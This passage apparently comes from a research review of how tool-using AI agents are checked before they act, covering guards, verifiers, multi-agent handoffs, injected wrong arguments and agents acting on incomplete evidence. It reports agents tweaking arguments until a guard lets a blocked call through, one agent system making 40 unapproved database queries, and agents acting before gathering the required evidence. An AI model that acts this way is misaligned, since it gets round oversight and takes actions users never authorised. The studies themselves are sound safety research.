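Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard and their own verifier, PolicyGuard, on the 26 airline tasks that require a change. Under each, they measured the share of executed mutating calls that followed a skipped read. These shares aren't comparable with the 8% to 17% above, which is a share of runs, not calls. The number of calls in each cell is estimated by multiplying the share by the number of executed mutating calls.

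| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8% (about 49) | 38.5% (about 23) | 29.1% (about 36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% (about 25) | 35.5% (about 21) | 4.2% (about 7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% (about 34) | 22.2% (about 14) | 15.9% (about 20) |

The estimates are slightly too high, because the totals also include a few changes made on tasks that call for a refusal.

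ToolGuard raised the share for all three agents. Kang and colleagues suggest that when ToolGuard blocks a call, agents change the arguments until it passes, without doing the missing lookup. PolicyGuard's messages specify the missing step, so the agent is more likely to do it.

The counts suggest another explanation. With ToolGuard, each agent executed only about 60 changes, compared with 146 to 183 without a guard. The estimated number of changes after a skipped read fell for every agent, from about 108 to 58 in total, but other changes fell further. With Claude, executed changes dropped from 168 to 59, while those after a skipped read dropped only from about 25 to 21. ToolGuard doesn't distinguish informed calls from lucky ones, so it can stop many informed calls while stopping few lucky ones.

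In total, PolicyGuard left about 63 changes with a skipped read, slightly more than ToolGuard. Its shares are lower mainly because it let a much larger number of informed changes run. Claude was the only model with which it left clearly fewer changes with a skipped read than ToolGuard.

These calls arguably shouldn't count as near-misses under ToolGuard, because its functions look up the relevant records themselves before they let a change run. Kang and colleagues estimate that the functions make 7 to 10 such lookups per run on these tasks, but the near-miss rate counts only the agent's own reads. For the rules these functions check, the agent doesn't need to read the records itself, and a call that passes doesn't depend on luck.

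This objection applies only to rules that the guard encodes correctly. The agent may also need the record for something else, such as telling the customer which flights she is about to lose before she confirms. The objection also doesn't apply to PolicyGuard, whose verifier makes no lookups and depends on what the agent has read. The verifier is instructed to treat a skipped required step as unmet, yet 29% of GPT 5.4's changes ran after a skipped read. The verifier may have accepted claims without evidence, or the count may include reads that the policy doesn't always require.

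A more direct remedy is to require the agent to read a record before changing it. The read-before-write gate of Reddy and colleagues, described earlier, would catch a cancellation by an agent that had never opened the reservation. It would not catch the most common near-miss in Rabinovich and colleagues' results, where the agent changes a reservation without looking up the new flight, because the flight is a separate record.

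FORGE's rules instead specify the lookups that particular changes require. In 600 airline runs by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE blocked only one call because the agent hadn't looked up the reservation. In 1,368 retail runs, it blocked 29 calls because the agent hadn't checked that a product was available. These models seem to open the reservation almost every time, so the lookups they still skip are more likely to involve other records.

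### Violations in relabelled runs

Near-miss rates cover only skipped reads. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, looked for breaches of any policy rule. They propose insurance in which an agent's provider deposits money and pays the user if the records prove that the agent broke a promised rule. To test it, they needed to know which runs contained violations, and τ³-bench's own checks don't establish that.

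Each run's label is the majority vote of three language models. On the airline and retail tasks, GLM-4.7-Flash broke at least one rule in 123 of 164 runs (75%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163 (93%). Both models are small, so the strongest agents may have much lower rates. On a separate benchmark of office tasks, the labels show violations in 8 of 60 runs by the larger GLM-5.2.

To check the labels, two people independently labelled 30 random τ³-bench runs and resolved their differences. The models' majority label matched theirs in 27. This is weaker support than it seems, because the models found a violation in 84% of all the runs. If people found violations at a similar rate, always answering "violation" would match their labels in about 25 of the 30 runs. The high violation rates also include runs that failed the official score and count any run with even one minor breach, so they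 don't measure how many successful runs contained a breach.

Hua and colleagues then tested how many of these runs a program could identify. Using only the records that the benchmark normally keeps, their coded rules detected a violation in 49 of the 274 runs that contained one (18%). When they added a tool through which the agent asks for permission and receives the answer as structured data, detection rose to 164 runs (60%), which still left 110 undetected. The rules raised one false alarm among the 53 runs without a violation. The rise in detection shows that many of the breaches depended on what the customer had authorised, which the ordinary records contain only as conversation.

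It isn't always clear which reads a policy requires. On the office tasks, one coded rule required the agent to read a document before giving an outsider access to it. The rule raised an alarm even when the user had explicitly asked the agent to share the document, but the labelling models did not label this a violation. Before a detector can count skipped reads, an operator has to decide whether such an instruction makes the read unnecessary.

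### Facts lost between components

The fact that triggers a rule can appear many steps before the action the rule requires. An agent at a bank may learn early in a conversation that a company has a hidden owner, and later have to screen that owner before opening the account. If one model handles the whole case, the fact stays in its context. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested what happens when several components share the work and pass each other written summaries.

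The experiment used 100 generated variants of five simulated bank cases involving identity checks and money-laundering rules. In the first design, a single agent did everything. In the second, one component spoke to the customer, another did research and a third made the decision, and each received only the previous summary. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to subagents and received only their reports. The table shows how often the summaries lost a fact after a component had found it, for facts that had to pass through two handoffs in the divided designs.

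| Model | Single agent | Three-stage pipeline | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent must score zero because it has no handoff at which to lose a fact. The much lower rates for gpt-4.1-mini suggest that better models write more complete summaries.

A missing fact can make the bank too lenient or too strict. With Qwen and the coordinator design, the hidden owner was found in 10 of 25 runs, but the summaries omitted the owner in eight of those, and the agent didn't do the required screening. In another case, the customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks. His date of birth and nationality showed that he was a different man, so the policy forbade escalating the case. The agent discovered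 the mismatch in 16 of 25 runs, but the summaries omitted it in 14 of those, which led to needless escalation.

The coordinator design found relevant facts more often than the single agent but was also more likely to lose them. With Qwen, it found them in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, but lost them in 22 of those 27.

A verifier that reads only the deciding component's conversation would see the same incomplete summary, so it couldn't detect the omission. A final-state score could still catch the error if the reference included the correct escalation or screening, so this kind of failure is more likely to escape the checks than the score.

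The experiment has serious limits. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main test completed the task with no critical violation and the correct decision about escalation, so the experiment shows that facts disappear from summaries but not how many otherwise compliant runs this would spoil. The scorer may also count a paraphrased fact as lost, because it searches the summaries for specific words. Li and Wang acknowledge that better instructions for writing summaries might reduce the loss.

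In a system with several components, a breach can also escape the score. MALADE is a group of five agents that answers questions about drug safety, such as whether a drug raises the risk of kidney failure. One agent must get approval before it queries a US Food and Drug Administration database, and it needs new approval each time another agent gives it work. When Palumbo and colleagues ran the system 15 times without FORGE, it made 40 unapproved queries and answered correctly every time. With FORGE, no unapproved query went through, and all 15 answers were again correct. A score based on the answers would have rated the two versions equally.

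## Which permitted calls are still the wrong thing to do?

A tool call can have the right form, refer to real records and break no rule, yet still fail to do what the user asked. The agent may cancel the wrong booking, for example, or act before it knows enough. The available studies don't give the share of residual errors that are of this kind, but they show that such errors can make many tasks fail and that current models still make some of them. In one experiment, when agents' calls ran without errors, a single wrong argument made them fail two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have got right. In another, with models from 2026, agents often acted before they had collected the required evidence. A check can catch some of these errors by comparing the call with the request and the records, but only if those show what the user wants.

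### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Can a check before the call detect it? | Does a final-state score detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The customer has two bookings, and the agent cancels the one she wants to keep | Only if the conversation shows which one she means | Yes |
| Poor choice | The customer wants to use the gift card with the smallest balance, and the agent charges another of his cards | Yes, if it compares the call with the request and the balances | Yes, if the reference has the right card |
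| Extra change | The agent returns two orders as asked and also changes the delivery address | Yes, if it compares the call with the request | Yes, if it compares the whole database |
| Omitted action | The agent cancels one of two bookings and ends the conversation | No, because there is no call to check | Yes |
| Acting too soon | The agent refunds a charge as a duplicate without looking for the original, and it happens to be a duplicate | Yes, if it checks what the agent has read | No |

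Omissions, though not calls themselves, belong with these errors because every call in the run was permitted. Acting too soon is a near-miss if the action turns out to be allowed.

Poor choices are especially hard to score. The gift card example comes from *SABER*'s list of corrections, where the original τ-bench answer used the wrong card. In another airline task, the customer wanted the second-cheapest option and several bookings qualified, but the reference accepted only one.

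These errors may be common among the failures that gates don't catch, such as the wrongful writes in the study by Zhang, Kweon and Han that broke no encoded rule. Some of those writes, though, may have broken rules that nobody had encoded.

### The effect of one wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) planted wrong arguments in agents' calls to simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Before running an agent's first call, the software replaced one argument. It changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or swapped one patient's identifier for another's. The new value fitted the schema, and the agent continued with the result of the altered call. Every kind of replacement except one, an invented event identifier, would also have passed a check that the record exists.

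Gurram ran each task with and without the replacement, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3. A program scored the runs by recomputing what the correct calls would have returned. A run passed only if the agent had used the right tools with the right arguments, left the data in the correct state and given an answer supported by the correct results.

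In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded without the replacement and failed with it. In 47 pairs, the opposite happened. The error rate therefore rose by

(286 − 47)/1,085 = 22.0 percentage points,

from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many runs contained malformed calls or no calls at all, and a wrong argument does no harm in a call that never runs. In 376 pairs, the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. The error rate in this group rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%, and 186 of the 277 tasks that had succeeded without the replacement failed with it. Gurram selected the group by what happened after the replacement, so this comparison is less reliable than the overall one.

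The scoring rule alone explains few of these failures. It fails any agent that never repeats the call correctly, even if the answer is correct. Of the 286 spoiled runs, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, but in 135 of those the answer also contained values that the correct results didn't support.

Gurram then scored the same pairs in three other ways.

| Scoring method | Change in error rate, all pairs | Change in error rate, calls ran cleanly |
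|---|---|---|
| Program that recomputes the correct results | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | +4.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Majority of three model judges | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| Substring test | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The three judges together detected about a ninth of the overall effect and a fifth of the effect in runs with clean calls. The substring test, which checks whether the answer contains words from a reference text, suggested that wrong arguments made the agents slightly better. An answer about the wrong city can still contain the word "weather", so the test doesn't detect the mistake. That alone doesn't explain why the error rate appeared to fall.

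The judges did badly mainly because they lacked the information they needed. They compared each answer with a stored text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task but doesn't contain the correct temperature. Three human annotators had the same difficulty when they labelled a sample of runs using these texts. The program disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could score. When Gurram checked those 18 against the recomputed results, the program was right on 16, the annotators were right on none, and two were ambiguous. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

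A simple monitor in code also failed to detect the altered calls. Its rule for repeated tool errors fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the replacement. Another rule checked the answer for numbers that no tool had returned, but an agent passes this check if it accurately reports the weather the tool returned for Manchester, even if the user asked about another city.

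The experiment measures the damage from a wrong argument, not how often agents choose one. The harm could be greater when the agent makes the mistake itself. In the experiment, an agent that had asked about London received a result for Manchester, which gave it a chance to notice the error. An agent that chose the wrong city itself would get the result it expected. But all seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and the prompt didn't show them the tools' parameter schemas, so newer models given the schemas might recover more often.

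Models that used tools less also appeared more robust. The replacement raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points because the model made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and it failed about 95% of tasks with or without the replacement.

### Acting or stopping before the evidence is complete

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents find out enough before they act. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and legal work. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before refunding it, the agent has to establish that this charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. If R(a) is the set of facts that action a requires, then

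a is supported if and only if the agent has established every fact in R(a) before a.

The evidence also has to be about the right record. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts are equal. A program checks all this from the recorded calls and results, without a model judge.

In 175 cases, the agent should take no action, but only after doing the investigation that justifies that decision. Another 131 cases require exactly one action. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its calls to the tools). The table gives results from each developer's own harness or the one associated with its models. "Stopped too early" is a share of all runs on the no-action cases, and "acted too early" is a share of the single-action runs in which the agent tried to act.

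| Model | Stopped too early | Acted too early | Success if it acted after a full investigation | Success on all single-action cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.9% | 38.8% | 100% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.4% | 38.9% | 100% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21.7% | 37.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.9% | 66.9% | 97.7% | 32.1% |

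Across both harnesses, agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act, and stopped too early in 21.7% to 62.9% of the no-action runs. A final-state score would miss every run in which the agent stopped too early, because the agent correctly left the data unchanged in those runs.

An agent fails a case if it skips one required lookup, even if its action was correct, so these rates don't measure how often agents took harmful actions. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the early actions were wrong. Single-action cases require an average of 6.5 lookups, which leaves many chances to miss one. In one legal workflow, Claude Opus 5 filed a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task, then failed at the last step because it had not read one required rule. Some employers might not mind this omission, though the requirements were not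 arbitrary. Two annotators who reviewed a sample of cases agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary.

Agents rarely chose the wrong target once they had all the evidence. In nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, at most 7% of single-action runs failed after a full investigation. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the shared harness, at 17%. In one such failure, GPT-5.6 Sol read that the citation set it had to submit was "cites_filtered_v3" but submitted "cset_filtered_61". Lin and colleagues don't give a separate rate for evidence about the wrong record, but their scoring program rejected such evidence in all 20 test cases.

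They also removed one decisive record from 43 single-action cases and ran the cases with three of the models. The agents still acted in 47% to 53% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had queried the tool that should have returned the record, then acted without it. A warning in the instructions that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. When the requester claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record, the agents acted in only 14% to 23% of runs, possibly because they treated the claim as suspicious.

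A gate that blocks a refund only when a record shows the customer is ineligible would let these actions through, because no record contradicts them. To block them, the gate would have to require evidence that each condition is met.

### Extra and missing changes

SABER's developers examined which steps turn a successful run into a failed one. They define a decisive deviation as the earliest step at which a failed run departs from a successful reference. They then tested a simpler idea, whether runs fail more often when the number of mutating calls is wrong. For each run they calculated

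d = |mutating calls in the run − mutating calls in the reference|

and the same difference for lookups, and used both to predict success with a logistic regression. The analysis dates from December 2025 and covers Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each extra or missing mutating call reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and 87% to 96% on retail tasks, depending on the model. Each extra or missing lookup reduced them by less than 10%. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has odds of 3 to 1. Cutting those odds by 92% gives 0.24 to 1, or a success rate of 19%, and cutting them by 96% gives a success rate of 11%. The paper's figures are inconsistent, since it also gives a reduction of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks and 19% for that model's lookups.

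The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the benchmark passes a run only if the final data match the reference. An extra change will nearly always spoil that match, while a lookup can't. The regression is good evidence that extra and missing changes are associated with failure on these tasks, but it can't detect when the agent chooses the wrong record. An agent that cancels the wrong booking makes one mutating call, just like the reference, so d = 0. The regression also doesn't show that a missing call caused the failure, since an agent that had already gone wrong might give up before making it.

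Lin and colleagues measured a failure closer to omission, in which a run completed at least one action but didn't finish the workflow correctly. This happened in 10% to 33% of runs on tasks that required several dependent actions. An agent can also fail without breaking any rule. In *R2A-Sales*, Qin and Zhao (2026) use the term "safe stall" for cases where a simulated sales agent uses up its six turns without breaking a rule or reaching an acceptable ending. Eight models applied the sales rules correctly to 90% to 99% of single questions, but only 3% to 17% of their conversations both followed the rules and reached a safe ending. The remaining conversations include both stalls and rule breaches, and Qin and Zhao don't claim that every scenario was solvable.

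A successful run can also hide earlier calls that couldn't execute. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Llama-4 Maverick follow an unchecked plan on 200 BFCL tasks and checked whether each call could execute. The model succeeded on 148 tasks, but in 138 of those it had earlier made a call that couldn't. An agent might, for example, try to remove a contact without the required identifier, get an error, look up the identifier and try again. The failed attempt takes extra time but leaves the data intact.

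Executability doesn't measure whether a permitted call was the right one, as Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that cancels the wrong booking without any errors gets a perfect executability score. When a verifier checked Llama-4 Maverick's plans in advance, the share of runs with no invalid calls rose from 5% to 88%, but success rose only from 74% to 79%. The agent would have recovered from most of the invalid calls that the verifier prevented.

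### Is the user's intent out of reach?

Arguably, no check can validate calls of this kind. Whether a cancellation is right depends on what the customer wants, but a check can use only the call, the records, the policy and the conversation. For example, a request to cancel "the one from this morning" may fit two bookings equally well.

The argument is correct about such requests, and a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem. But it applies only where the conversation leaves the choice open. The questions in Gurram's experiment named the city or the patient, so the intent was available in text. Gurram compared each call's arguments with the request on recorded runs, which separated altered runs from normal ones. The test was partly circular because the software had deliberately inserted values that differed from the request. Gurram presents the idea only as a direction for future work.

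The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that acts too soon. Software can check from the run whether the agent looked up a charge before refunding it, and this check doesn't require knowing what the customer wants.

A model judge can infer some of the intent if it has the right evidence. Lin and colleagues gave models a proposed action and asked whether to allow it, block it or wait for more information. The test had 33 valid actions, 33 with one plausible wrong argument and 33 with a decisive record missing. With the relevant evidence supplied, Claude Opus 5 judged all 99 correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 98 correctly. When the models had to look up the evidence themselves, they were right in 95% and 94% of cases, respectively. Each model ran in its developer's own harness for these results. In the shared harness, Claude scored only 73% on the lookup version, partly because many of its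 answers had the wrong format.

The same models completed only 60% and 53% of single-action cases under the strict scoring described earlier. The two tests differ in more than one way, but the comparison suggests that judging a specific proposal is easier than investigating and constructing one. This is a reason to give a verifier its own access to the records. PolicyGuard's verifier lacked that access and mainly checked policy compliance, which may help explain why it barely changed results on tasks that required an action.

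Asking the customer can reveal intent that is missing from the conversation. In *SABER*, a second model describes each proposed change in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and asks the customer to confirm it. On corrected airline tasks, this raised the success of Qwen3-235B-Thinking by about 10 points. Reminding the agent of the rules before each change had a similar effect, and doing both brought success to 78.7%. Customers would have to confirm only the 14% to 18% of steps that make changes.

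The airline's policy already tells agents to ask for confirmation, so some of the gain may come from asking more reliably or describing the change more clearly. The test also doesn't show which errors the users caught. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, working from a script of what they wanted. A real customer may approve a change without reading it closely, though a message that gives the destination and date would make a wrong booking easier to notice.

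Confirmation can't reveal an omission, because the agent proposes nothing for the customer to confirm. A check at the end of the task can reveal one if it compares the agent's actions with everything the customer requested, as Gecko's judge did.

Benchmarks probably make intent look easier to recover than it is, because their designers try to remove ambiguity from the customers' scripts. Even so, when Gurram audited the stored reference calls for 945 tasks, the calls for 360 tasks (38%) contradicted the request the agent received. Real customers may start the conversation undecided between two options, in which case there is no settled intent to check a call against until the agent asks.

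The evidence supports comparing a call's arguments with the user's request and asking the user to confirm any changes first, but none of these studies measured how many permitted but wrong calls either method catches in live conversations.
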